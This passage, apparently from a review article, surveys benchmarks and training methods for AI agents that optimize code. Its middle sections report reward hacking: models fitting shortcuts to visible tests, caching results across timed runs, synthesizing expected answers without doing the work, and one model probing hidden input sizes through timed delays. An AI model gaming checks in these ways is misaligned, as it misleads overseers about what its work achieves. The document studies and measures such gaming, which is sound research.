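- In Tornado, a library for web servers, o4-mini added a shortcut that sends data directly when nothing else is waiting. The human rewrote the whole buffer so that it copied less data.
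- In a pandas lookup function, Claude 3.5 added a shortcut and a cache for exact matches. The human made the underlying search faster for every kind of lookup.
- In a pandas sorting function, o4-mini sorted whole-number codes directly inside that one function. The human improved code that several sorting functions share.

In the other two, the model's approach was better than the human's. In the pandas function, Claude 3.5 counted the matches before reserving memory. In Pillow's frame counter, o4-mini cut the growth rate from O(n²) to O(n), while the human expert had only added a simple check.

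Pillow's test files had between one and five frames, so the speedup of about 4.2× is weak evidence of how running time grows with the number of frames. Much of the speedup may come from doing less work per frame, which is a constant-factor gain. The speedup could be far larger on a medical scan with hundreds of frames, but the benchmark didn't time one.

These models often failed even when they had the right idea. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini written plans that described the expert's optimization and named the files to change, but its success rate on a single attempt was still only 5.7%. With ten attempts, the model succeeded on 21.4% of tasks where the expert had changed only Python code and 4.0% of the rest.

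Results were similar on AlgoTune, another 2025 benchmark. Poličar and colleagues report that models achieved only modest speedups over mature numerical libraries and discovered no algorithmic improvements.

### SWE-fficiency: the gap to experts

Ma and colleagues built a larger benchmark, with 498 past optimizations from nine Python libraries. The agent receives a library's codebase and a workload, which is a slow piece of code that uses the library. It has to make the workload run faster by editing the library, without breaking the library's tests.

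The score on each task is the model's speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert achieves 5× and the model 1.2×, the model scores 0.24. These are the results for two of the 15 models:

| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 9% | 11% |
| Slower than the original | 1% | 3% |
| Faster than the original, but not than the expert's version | 47% | 34% |
| Faster than the expert's version | 43% | 52% |
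| Overall score | 0.225× | 0.148× |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest overall score of any model, at less than a quarter of expert performance. It still beat the expert on 43% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half.

The overall score is so low because it is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the tasks where a model falls furthest behind the expert. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000×. A model that left the code unchanged on that task would score 0.001, the lowest score allowed. If it matched the expert on the other 497 tasks, its overall score would still be 0.33×.

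The models fell behind the experts when the expert's speedup was large or the workload took a long time to run. The length of the expert's patch made little difference, which suggests that finding the right code to change is harder than writing a lot of it. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the model never edited. Agents that fell short of the expert also tended to stop after 30 to 50 actions, although they were allowed 100.

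Ma and colleagues found that models tended to add shortcuts, such as caches and early exits for special cases, while experts reduced the time needed to handle each item. In one pandas task, the slow code compared two columns and turned every result into a general-purpose Python object. The expert avoided this conversion and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast.

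The expert's edit is clearly better, but it doesn't lower the growth rate, since both versions still handle each item once. Many of the "deeper" changes that models miss are constant-factor gains like this one. In another pandas task, GPT-5 mini found the larger constant-factor gain, speeding up the conversion of a column into a dictionary by 1.98×, compared with the expert's 1.38×.

None of this shows what share of the models' edits were algorithmic. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the experts' patches by type of optimization, but not the models' patches.

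### SWE-Opt: measurable gains

*SWE-Opt*, from June 2026, has 102 tasks from three Python data libraries and typically times each on six inputs. It counts a change in running time only if the change is clearly larger than the noise. Experts' patches met this standard on 93.1% of the tasks, with an average speedup of 15.5×. Three models working as agents met it on only 14.7% to 17.6%, even though their patches passed the correctness tests on 84% to 94% of the tasks.

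GPT-5.2 was tested on both benchmarks. It made the code faster on 86% of SWE-fficiency's tasks but had a measurable effect on only 14.7% of SWE-Opt's. One likely reason is that SWE-fficiency gives the agent the slow workload, so it can time its own edits, while SWE-Opt gives it a written description, so it has to build its own timing test. SWE-Opt also allows half as many steps, requires the agent to try to save memory as well as time, and uses a stricter noise filter that excludes small gains.

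On one SWE-Opt task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sped up a function that divides a long series of measurements into overlapping windows and keeps only the windows at regular intervals. The speedup looks algorithmic under the scaling test because it increased with the length of the series, reaching about 100× on large inputs. The patch also reduced memory use by a factor of about 16 at every length.

Large gains like this were rare. Working as an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a 25.3× speedup on the tasks with a measurable effect. This was higher than the experts' average, but a few tasks accounted for most of that average speedup.

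### A new way to count graphlets

In September 2026, Poličar and colleagues reported much stronger results from Claude Opus 5. The agent made only constant-factor gains in their openTSNE case, but in two other cases it reduced how fast running time grows with input size.

The first of these concerns graphlets, which are small connected patterns in a network. Researchers use them to describe a node's surroundings, for example a protein's position in a network of interacting proteins. For each node, a program counts how often it appears in each position of each pattern.

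The simplest method lists every pattern one by one, which takes far too long when nodes have many neighbours. An existing program called Orca avoids most of this work by calculating some counts from others. For example, if a node has 100 neighbours, they form 4,950 pairs. The two neighbours in each pair are either connected, which makes a triangle with the node, or not, which makes a three-node path with the node in the middle. Once the program has found 50 triangles, it can subtract to get the 4,900 paths without listing them.

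For patterns of up to five nodes, Orca reduces the expected running time from O(nd⁴) to O(nd³), where n is the number of nodes and d is the largest number of neighbours any node has. Poličar and colleagues asked the agent for a method that scales even better, and the agent produced a new algorithm after working on its own for several hours.

They tested it on a human protein network with about 22,000 nodes and 340,000 connections, or edges:

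| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Listing every pattern | 3.5 days (estimated) |
| Orca | 35 minutes |
| The agent's algorithm | 13 seconds |

The new algorithm is about 160 times as fast as Orca on this network, and it was faster on every other network they tried. They also timed all three methods on random networks with 10,000 nodes and increasing numbers of edges. Running time grew roughly with the fourth power of the number of edges for the simplest method, the cube for Orca and the square for the new algorithm. Doubling the edges makes Orca take about eight times as long and the new algorithm about four times as long, so the speedup over Orca doubles.

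Poličar and colleagues measured this growth but did not prove it. All nodes in a random network have a similar number of neighbours, but many real networks have a few nodes with far more, so the running time may grow differently on those networks.

### Faster scores for gene sets

The other case is single-sample gene set enrichment analysis (ssGSEA), a common method in genetics. It ranks all the genes in a tissue sample by how active they are, then gives each set of related genes a score that shows whether they lie mostly near the top or bottom of the ranking.

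GSEApy, the fastest existing program, goes through the whole ranking for every score. Another program, GSVA, uses a formula that needs only the ranks of the genes in the set, but its code doesn't take advantage of this. The agent started from GSVA's formula and rewrote the calculation as a multiplication of two tables, one of which is mostly zeros, which the program can skip.

Suppose a sample has 20,000 genes and a typical set has 100. Scoring 2,000 sets in 1,000 samples produces two million scores. Going through the whole ranking for each score takes 40 billion steps, while looking only at the set's own genes takes 200 million.

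For that number of sets and samples, the agent's program took 2.2 seconds and GSEApy took five minutes. The speedup is 136× and grows with the number of gene sets. The agent didn't discover the formula behind the lower growth rate, but it wrote the first of these programs to benefit from it.

### Correctness checks and success rates

The new graphlet counts had to match those from Orca and the simplest method exactly, and the gene set scores had to match those from existing programs. Experts then reviewed the code. They included the original developers of openTSNE and Orca, some of whom also co-wrote the paper.

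Exact matches are strong evidence that the counting rules are right, because a mistake would usually produce wrong numbers somewhere, but they cover only the networks that the researchers tested. The simplest method would take days on a network the size of the protein one, so Orca is the only practical source of correct answers at that size.

The three cases show that an agent can find better algorithms, but not how often it does. Poličar and colleagues chose problems they knew well, with clear goals and answers that a program could check. They say that open-ended problems and those with hard-to-verify answers remain untested. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed on all three one time in eight.

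A larger test from October 2026 does give a rate, but for a different kind of change. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) created 65 tasks by adding known design flaws to applications made up of many small programs that communicate over a network. One such flaw is sending many small requests where one would do. An agent scores 100 on a task if it removes all of the added delay and 0 if it removes none or breaks the rules.

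The best of nine combinations of model and agent framework scored 42.0 on average. If a flaw had raised the response time from 100 ms to 200 ms, a score of 42.0 would mean reducing it to 158 ms. The most common failure was an edit that worked correctly but didn't make the application faster. The researchers tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the strongest models may do better.

### Lower growth without a faster program

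An algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size can still be useless in practice if it is faster only on inputs too large for any computer to handle. It is unclear whether this is true of a new algorithm that AI recently discovered for the logic problem 3-SAT.

A 3-SAT problem has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page from August 2026, lists the best growth rate known at that time as about 1.307ⁿ.

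In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the new method's running time must fall below 1.307ⁿ once n is large enough, but the notation doesn't determine how large.

Suppose a method with this kind of growth takes 2^(20√n) steps for n variables, an invented figure. For 100 variables, it would need about 10⁶⁰ steps, while the older method would need about 420 billion, which a computer can manage. The new method would be faster only beyond about 2,700 variables, where both would need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, too many for any computer to finish.

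These growth rates also describe the worst case, which everyday problems may not resemble. According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, programs often solve such logic problems very efficiently in practice, although some inputs still take exponential time. To be useful, a new algorithm would have to beat those programs on the problems people need to solve, and a lower worst-case growth rate doesn't show that it would.

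## Edits that fit the tests

A better algorithm and a faster input reader both still work on new data. Replacing cin with scanf, for example, saves time on any file with many numbers. The amount saved depends on how much text the program reads, not on which numbers the text contains.

The speedup from a test-fitted edit, or even the edit's correctness, depends on the particular inputs in the benchmark. On other inputs that the task allows, the new program may be no faster than the old one, or it may give wrong answers. A researcher can check for such edits by running both programs on new inputs, including the largest that the task allows.

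The last four edits in this table all fit the tests, roughly in order of how far they depart from the task:

| Edit | Still correct on new inputs? | Still faster on new inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with scanf instead of cin | Yes | Yes, if there is enough to read |
| Making an array smaller | Only if the data fits | Yes |
| Adding a shortcut for the kind of input in the test | Usually | Only on that kind of input |
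| Storing the result of one timed run for the next | Usually | Only if the same call comes again |
| Producing the expected answer without the work | No | Irrelevant, because the answer is wrong |

### Smaller arrays

Contest programs in C++ often declare arrays large enough for the biggest input the problem allows. In 10 of the 120 PIE rewrites that Shypula and colleagues examined by hand, the speedup came from making such arrays smaller. They caution that these speedups may not reflect real improvements.

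Declaring a large array takes almost no time by itself, because the operating system usually waits until the program uses the memory before providing it. The time goes into filling or searching the array. PIE's slow factorial program, for example, fills an array of 100,005 numbers whatever the input. A smaller array also fits more easily into the processor's cache.

The following program reads n whole numbers between 0 and 1,000,000 and prints the one that appears most often:

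```cpp
#include <cstdio>

const int SIZE = 1000001;
int seen[SIZE];

int main() {
    int n, x, best = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        scanf("%d", &x);
        seen[x]++;
    }
    for (int v = 0; v < SIZE; v++)
        if (seen[v] > seen[best])
            best = v;
    printf("%d\n", best);
}
```

The last loop checks all 1,000,001 counters, even if the input contains only three small numbers. If each check takes 1 ns and the rest of the program takes 1 ms, a run takes about 2 ms. Changing SIZE to 1,001 would cut the last loop to about 1 µs, a speedup of about 2× for the whole program.

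The new program passes every test in which no number is above 1,000. But this input is also legal:

```
3
7 5000 5000
```

The correct answer is 5,000. The new program has no counter for 5,000, so it writes to memory outside the array and may crash. If it doesn't crash, the last loop stops long before 5,000 and the program prints 7.

A safer edit would leave the array unchanged and stop the last loop at the largest number in the input. It would save nearly as much time on small numbers and still work on every legal input.

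PIE has many tests, but they don't help if none comes close to the limit. The contest collection behind PIE has only about four tests per problem, so Shypula and colleagues added tests generated by a language model. They also dropped the few tests that took more than two minutes in the simulator. Slow tests tend to have large inputs, so this may have removed some of the tests most likely to catch an array that is too small.

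Making an array smaller isn't always a mistake, because the original programmer may have reserved ten times more space than the problem requires. The 10 rewrites, about 8% of the sample, are therefore an upper limit on how many broke the program this way.

### Shortcuts for the input in the test

A fast path is code that handles one kind of input quickly and leaves the rest to the original code. Many good optimizations are fast paths, including the first two steps of the NumPy run that Deng and colleagues describe. A fast path fits the test when the input it handles is common in the test but rare in ordinary use.

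Shetty and colleagues found that agents in GSO often wrote code fitted to the one performance test they could see. In one task, OpenAI's o4-mini had to speed up ljust, a NumPy function that pads strings to a given width. The model's fast path worked only if the input arrays had matching shapes. GSO's hidden tests also use other inputs, so the attempt failed.

Another example involves a pandas function that can turn a period of time into text in many formats. The new version first checks whether the period is a month and the caller hasn't specified a format. If so, it writes the year and month directly, as in "2025-03". Otherwise, it calls the original function.

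The code still formats other dates correctly, but slightly more slowly because of the extra check. Suppose a test formats only months and the fast path makes it run 10 times faster. In an application that spends 5% of its formatting time on months, the same edit would make formatting less than 5% faster overall.

The model also put this code in a file that Python runs when it loads the library, and left the slow function unchanged. Shetty and colleagues saw o4-mini do this repeatedly. An expert would normally improve the function where it is, so every caller benefits.

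A shortcut can also depend on where the answer is in the input. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on short numerical routines, including one that finds the first match in a list. The agents could read the code that generated the practice inputs, and that code always put the only match in the same part of the list.

Twelve of the final programs, seven from Qwen3.8-27B and five from Kimi-K2.7, searched that part first. They gave the right answer on every input the practice generator could produce, but a wrong one if the list had an earlier match. More tests from the same generator would not have caught the error. The researchers scored the programs with a different generator, which always adds an earlier match, and all twelve failed.

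### Results stored between timed runs

Running times vary, so benchmarks often run a program many times and take the average. If every run has the same input, the program can do the work once, store the result and return it in all later runs.

Suppose a calculation takes 100 ms, and looking up its stored result takes 0.01 ms. The first run is as slow as before, but the average falls as the number of runs increases:

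| Timed runs | Average time | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 1× |
| 10 | 10 ms | 10× |
| 100 | 1.01 ms | 99× |
| 1,000 | 0.11 ms | 909× |

The program is the same in every row, so the speedup depends mostly on how many runs the benchmark's designers chose. If they used the median of 10 or more runs instead of the average, the speedup would be 10,000×.

Shetty and colleagues ran into this problem while building GSO. Some early tests contained hints that they would call a function repeatedly with the same arguments, and models responded by writing code that stored the function's output. The researchers removed the hints and moved the repetition outside the test script.

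In SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues tried to prevent the same trick by starting a new Python process for each timed run, which erases anything the previous run stored in Python's memory. Deng and colleagues found that agents could still gain from caching, because a single process could time the workload several times in a loop.

They measured the effect with a simple agent that was told only its code's running time after each attempt. The agent attempted 100 of the SWE-fficiency tasks, first with a script that timed repeated runs and then with one that timed only the first run. Success means reaching at least 95% of the expert's speedup, as in GSO.

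| Timing script | Successes | Successes labelled as hacks | Remaining successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 62 | 18 | 44 |
| First run only | 49 | 3 | 46 |

Of the 18 hacks in the first row, 14 stored results or kept some other information between runs. Changing the script removed most of the hacks but barely changed the number of other successes. The stored results had therefore inflated the score without showing that the agent was better at optimizing code. Each version ran only once, so the difference between 44 and 46 may be due to chance.

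A program can reuse a stored result and also contain a real improvement. Budanaz and colleagues describe a program by Qwen3.8-27B that had a speedup of 5,309× when the inputs stayed the same and 20× on new inputs. Storing the result had multiplied the measured speedup by about 265.

This program's cache was also unsafe. It recognized an input by its memory address and a few of its elements, so if other code changed an element the cache didn't check, the program could return the old answer.

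Caching is useful when the same request often repeats in ordinary use, and agents commonly use it in performance fixes on GitHub. Someone who calculates a result once and then moves on to new data gains nothing from it.

### Answers without the work

Some agents go further and write programs that produce the expected output without doing the task. Cui and colleagues found such programs when they audited the most extreme speedups in PERFOPT-Bench.

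In one case, the agent left the final validation code alone but studied how that code used the program, then rewrote the program to suit it. The new version was extremely fast on the benchmark, but the gain depended on how the benchmark tested the program.

The audit's most common label is "answer synthesis". Cui and colleagues later added rules that suggest what this can look like. One rule requires a dictionary, or map, to return the values the program stored in it rather than compute them from the keys.

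If tests store "value-17" under "key-17", "value-18" under "key-18" and so on, a lookup function can pass them all by copying the number from the key and putting "value-" in front of it, without storing or searching anything. The function would return wrong results for other data, such as phone numbers stored under people's names.

The audit lists seven shortcuts. Cui and colleagues give the original speedup for three of them, all above 100×, with the largest at 493×. The largest speedup that passed the review anywhere in the benchmark was 23.5×.

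They discarded one of the seven results, a 110× speedup, and left that entry blank. For the other six, the agents' second attempts under the stricter rules gave speedups from 1× to about 13×.

These figures show how misleading a score can be without a review. In one case, Kimi-K2.6 used a shortcut on the first attempt, and its second program was no faster than the original code. The figures don't measure how much of each original speedup was real, because the second attempt produced a different program.

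Six of the seven shortcuts came from agents that used GPT-5.5. But Kimi-K2.6 and a GPT-5.5 agent independently found the same kind of shortcut in an equation-solving task, so the design of that task probably made the shortcut easy to find. Cui and colleagues present the difference between models as an observation, not a measured rate.

The study is limited by its single runs and by having only one expert review the suspicious cases. The researchers also focused on extreme results, so a shortcut with a believable speedup of 5× could have remained in the scores.

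An agent may also try to discover the hidden inputs. In one task from Budanaz and colleagues' benchmark, the agent could submit trial programs but saw only their speedups. Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that waited for a time calculated from the hidden input sizes, so the reported speedup would have revealed those sizes. The attempt gained nothing because the final score used different inputs, and the agent's final program was about as fast as the original.

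### How often models game GSO

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain published HackDetector, a tool they built to find such edits in GSO automatically. It also checks for other ways of gaming the benchmark, such as tampering with the test environment or deleting features of the software to make it faster.

For each attempt, the system gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the human expert's patch, the model's patch and a short list of criteria for telling an improvement from a hack. GPT-5 judges the model's patch several times independently, and the system takes the majority verdict. If four of five verdicts were "hack", for example, the system would label the patch a hack with 80% confidence.

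On average, HackDetector labelled 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but those that passed still made up 18% of all attempts. This share was higher for some models and reached 30% for OpenAI's o3.

These are shares of all attempts, not of successes. A success must also meet GSO's speed requirement, and Shetty and Jain found that the hack rate fell as they raised that requirement. For instance, a fast path for the visible test may pass every correctness test without speeding up the hidden tests.

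Deng and colleagues published newer scores in July 2026. They combined GSO's detector with SWE-fficiency's, which looks for programs that check whether a timing loop is calling them and behave differently when it is. They compared PerfAgent with OpenHands, a general-purpose agent framework. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

| Benchmark | Model and framework | Success rate | Hack-adjusted |
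|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| GSO | GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 44.1% | 39.2% |
| GSO | Kimi-K2, OpenHands | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| GSO | Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 10.8% | 5.9% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | GPT-5.1, OpenHands | 27% | 26% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | GPT-5.1, PerfAgent | 75% | 74% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | Kimi-K2, OpenHands | 26% | 22% |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | Kimi-K2, PerfAgent | 46% | 32% |

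The effect varies widely by model. With OpenHands on GSO, the adjustment removed only one of GPT-5.1's 21 successes but six of Kimi-K2's ten. A strict speed requirement therefore doesn't exclude every hack, though these counts are small and come from single runs.

With GPT-5.1, PerfAgent also lost more successes on GSO than OpenHands did (five versus one), though PerfAgent had started with more than twice as many.

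Budanaz and colleagues flagged a much smaller share of programs, 54 of 10,633, or about 0.5%. The two rates aren't comparable, because their automatic checks look for signs such as impossible speeds, deliberate delays and code that reads the clock, and an ordinary fast path would trigger none of these. The twelve programs that began their search in the wrong part of the list failed the correctness tests instead.

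### Errors by the judge

HackDetector's verdicts come from a language model, so they can be wrong. A majority vote reduces random errors. If each verdict had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong about 6% of the time. But all the verdicts come from the same model with the same instructions, so if GPT-5 misinterprets what a patch does, it may make the same mistake every time.

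Shetty and Jain tuned the system by checking hundreds of patches it had flagged as hacks. Such checks reveal legitimate patches that were flagged wrongly, but they are much less useful for finding hacks the system missed, because it never flagged them.

How often harmless responses are wrongly flagged can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares several models at detecting reward hacking, another name for gaming a score. At the same cut-off, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless responses, Qwen 3.5 Flash 3.5%, and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. A judge with GPT-5 Nano's error rate would flag about 35 of 100 honest patches as hacks, more than HackDetector's average for real attempts. HackDetector uses the larger GPT-5, so these figures don't give its error rate.

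*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, found that model judges detected it much more effectively than held-out tests, which the agent can't see. Agents often combined a general method with code that fitted the visible tests, so their programs also passed many of the held-out ones. Failing a held-out test doesn't prove reward hacking either, because the program may just have a bug.

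Fast paths are especially hard to judge because a useful one can look much like one that fits the test. Deng and colleagues reviewed every flagged patch by hand, but they still warn that the detector may miss subtle hacks or flag legitimate fast paths.

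## How rewards and scoring rules favour one kind of edit

Even if a benchmark catches every hack, its scoring rule still affects which legitimate edits score best. Depending on the rule, a 1.4× speedup and a 20× speedup can earn the same score or very different ones. The rule matters even more in training, where the score becomes the model's reward and the model learns to make whichever edits raise it.

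### Two edits under four scores

As an invented example, suppose a model can try one of two edits on a slow program. An algorithm rewrite would make the program 20 times as fast but has only a 30% chance of passing the tests. An I/O edit would make it only 1.4 times as fast but has a 95% chance of passing.

If a failure counts as 1×, as in PIE, the mean speedups are:

rewrite: 0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 1 = 6.70

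I/O edit: 0.95 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.38

A researcher who wants very large speedups to count for less can average the natural logarithms of the speedups. A failure recorded as a speedup of 1 then adds nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The researcher can also count the attempts that are correct and at least 10% faster, or average the logarithms but score each failure as −1.

| Score | Rewrite, one attempt | I/O edit, one attempt | Rewrite, best of eight | I/O edit, best of eight |
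|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup | 6.70 | 1.38 | 18.9 | 1.40 |
| Mean log speedup | 0.90 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 0.34 |
| Share at least 10% faster | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Mean log speedup, failure = −1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.77 | 0.34 |

With one attempt, the rewrite scores higher on mean speedup and mean log speedup. The I/O edit scores higher on the 10% threshold, which counts a 20× speedup the same as a 1.4× one. It also scores higher on the log score with a penalty for failure, but the rewrite would score higher there if the penalty were below about 0.89.

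PIE reports both a mean speedup and "percent optimized", the share of programs made at least 10% faster. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Shypula and colleagues found that a fine-tuned CodeLlama 13B had a higher mean speedup than GPT-4 with retrieved examples (5.65× against 3.93×), but GPT-4 had a higher percent optimized (76% against 67%). By these figures, the programs that CodeLlama improved became about 8 times as fast on average, and those that GPT-4 improved became about 5 times as fast.

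In GSO, the threshold depends on the human expert's speedup. If the expert achieved 10×, the I/O edit in the example would never succeed, and the rewrite would succeed 30% of the time. If the expert achieved 1.4×, the I/O edit would succeed 95% of the time. GSO therefore favours ambitious edits only on tasks where the expert found a large gain.

### The best of several attempts

Drawing more samples helps the risky edit most. If each rewrite has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of eight works is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. With only two attempts, the rewrite already scores higher than the I/O edit on the log score with a penalty. The I/O edit stays narrowly ahead only on the 10% threshold.

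The same effect appears in PIE. When Shypula and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to make programs faster, 81% of its first attempts passed the tests and 16% were at least 10% faster. With the best of eight attempts, these figures rose to 99% and 39%. To get the higher rates, a developer has to test and time all eight programs.

Choosing the fastest passing program also increases the risk from weak tests. Suppose one candidate in 100 is extremely fast because it skips necessary work, and the tests don't catch the error. Eight samples include such a program about 8% of the time, and 1,024 samples almost always do. The researcher would then select that program.

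### What an average hides

Suppose a model leaves 30 programs unchanged, speeds up 60 by 1.3× and speeds up 10 by 50×.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean speedup | 6.1× |
| Geometric mean | 1.7× |
| Median | 1.3× |
| Harmonic mean | 1.3× |
| Share at least 10% faster | 70% |

None of the 100 programs has a speedup near the mean of 6×, so the mean doesn't show how much faster the model typically makes a program. Without the ten largest speedups, the mean would be 1.2×.

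The mean is also a poor guide to what researchers should improve next. Raising the ten large speedups from 50× to 55× adds 0.5 to the mean, while raising all sixty small ones from 1.3× to 2× adds only 0.42. But if each program originally took one second, the first change saves about 0.02 seconds in total and the second saves about 16 seconds.

The harmonic mean avoids this problem because it averages the new running times, each as a share of the old one, before converting the result back to a speedup:

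harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean in GSO to combine a patch's speedups on the different tests of one task. Their example is a patch with speedups of 0.1× and 1,000× on two tests. The geometric mean is 10×, although one test now takes ten times as long. The harmonic mean is 0.2×, which is also the speedup in total time if each test used to take one second, because the total rises from two seconds to just over ten.

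Scoring by the harmonic mean of the speedups on each test makes it hard to score well with a shortcut for one kind of input. If a patch makes one of five tests almost instant and leaves the others unchanged, the harmonic mean is at most 1.25×.

But the same rule can undervalue a better algorithm. Suppose a new algorithm has speedups of 0.9×, 1×, 1×, 1.2× and 30× on five increasingly large inputs. Its harmonic mean is 1.26×, slightly below that of a constant-factor edit that gives 1.3× on all five. Dividing total old time by total new time would probably reverse the ranking, because the largest input usually takes most of the time.

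Another option is to count how often each competitor has the fastest result. Cui and colleagues report both this count and the geometric mean for PERFOPT-Bench, and the two measures produce different rankings. GLM-5.1 leads by geometric mean but isn't the fastest on any of the 12 tasks, while GPT-5.5 is the fastest on four in each of its two agent frameworks.

### Training on measured speed

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, a system gives each one a reward, and training makes programs with high rewards more likely. Since 2025, several groups have based the reward on running time.

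The simplest reward can teach a model to leave code unchanged. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on slow programs from PIE in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. A correct rewrite earned a reward equal to its speedup in the gem5 simulator, and a failed one earned 0. Copying the original program was a safe way to earn 1, since its speed didn't change.

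GRPO and RLOO, two standard training methods that aim for the highest average reward, both led the model to copy its input. More than 98% of the model's programs passed the tests, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original.

This is partly because, before training, 74.4% of the model's programs failed, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster. The faster programs would have needed an average speedup of about 36× for this mix to get more reward than copying the original program.

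The researchers' own method, TailRL, gives more weight to rare, high rewards. For each possible level of reward, the attempts that exceeded it share one unit of credit. If four attempts earn 0, 1, 1 and 5, the three successful ones share the credit for the levels from 0 to 1, and the fastest gets all the credit from 1 to 5. The fastest therefore gets 4.33 units and the other two get 0.33 each, a ratio of 13 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for the original rewards. This trains the model for best-of-k at many values of k at once, with a weight of 1/k for each.

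With TailRL, the average reward reached 2.92, and the best of 1,024 attempts on new programs averaged 7.7×. More of its single attempts failed, but its average reward was nearly three times that of copying. So GRPO and RLOO got stuck on copying before the model had learned anything better, even though copying wasn't the best strategy for their own objective.

However, a reward for rare, large speedups doesn't necessarily produce better algorithms. In the paper's example, a program counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another by filling in a table. TailRL's best rewrite is 27 times as fast but fills in the same table in the same way. It uses scanf and printf, stores the words in plain arrays and no longer clears a table of about a million entries before using it. The untrained model's best rewrite also stopped clearing the table and reached 5.05×, so the remaining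 factor of about five probably comes mostly from the changes to I/O and string storage. The timed words were probably short, because both versions would spend most of their time filling in the table if the words were long.

### What a speed-trained model learned

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which edits this kind of training encourages. The models in the study write Python solutions to contest problems from the problem statement alone, so they have no slow program to copy. Human solutions to the same problems set the standard for speed.

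They tried many rewards on Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results for single attempts on new problems:

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness, with added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Correctness and running time, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% |
| Correctness and running time, added tests | 43.1% | 21.7% |
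| Correct and in the fastest 30%, all or nothing | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Separate rewards for correctness and speed, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

Rewarding shorter running times barely helped. The original tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so timing noise could hide a real gain. Adding separate rewards for correctness and speed made the model less accurate, because a fast but wrong program could still earn a reward. Training collapsed when only speed was rewarded.

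The all-or-nothing reward worked best, even though it gives no extra credit for going beyond the threshold. Rewards that varied smoothly with speed did worse. Chambon and colleagues think this is because they pass more of the timing noise on to the model.

To find out what training had changed, the researchers compared two versions of CWM 32B, a larger model from Meta. One had trained for speed as well as correctness and the other for correctness alone. They took each version's fastest correct solution out of 20 attempts. The speed-trained version was faster on 200 of the 224 problems where the two solutions differed clearly in speed. A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, then classified the main reason for the difference on 174 of those problems:

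| Why the speed-trained version was faster | Share of classified problems |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | 47% |
| Constant-factor tweaks | 34% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Refined algorithm | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Different algorithm | 1% |

According to the judge, the speed-trained version beat the correctness-trained version with a lower growth rate on 13% of these problems. The fastest human solutions did so on 22%, so the model missed some opportunities for better algorithms.

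These shares are approximate. GPT-OSS could tell which of two programs was faster only 68% of the time, and the researchers discarded problems where it was usually wrong. They suspect that I/O edits are easier to recognize, which would inflate the 47%. If none of the 50 unclassified problems involved I/O, the true share would be about 37%. GPT-OSS also had to choose a single reason, even when a program was faster for several.

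The reward probably explains part of this pattern. A program that reaches the fastest 30% earns the same reward whether it uses a better input reader or a better algorithm, and the input reader is easier to learn because it works on almost every problem. The correctness-trained version may also have needed good algorithms to pass the tests in time, which would leave fewer algorithmic gains.

### Lazy optimization in GPU kernels

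A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In a common training task, the model receives code written with the machine-learning library PyTorch and tries to speed it up by writing its own kernels.

*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "lazy optimization" for kernels that are correct but too trivial to bring a meaningful speedup. Shetty and colleagues use it more broadly, for edits such as changing compiler flags or adding fast paths for particular inputs.

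Liu and colleagues initially gave each correct program a reward of 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3×. The share of programs that at least matched PyTorch's speed kept rising during training, but the share that reached 1.2× stalled after about 100 steps. A correct program with no speedup already earned 2, and reaching 1.2× raised that only to 2.2.

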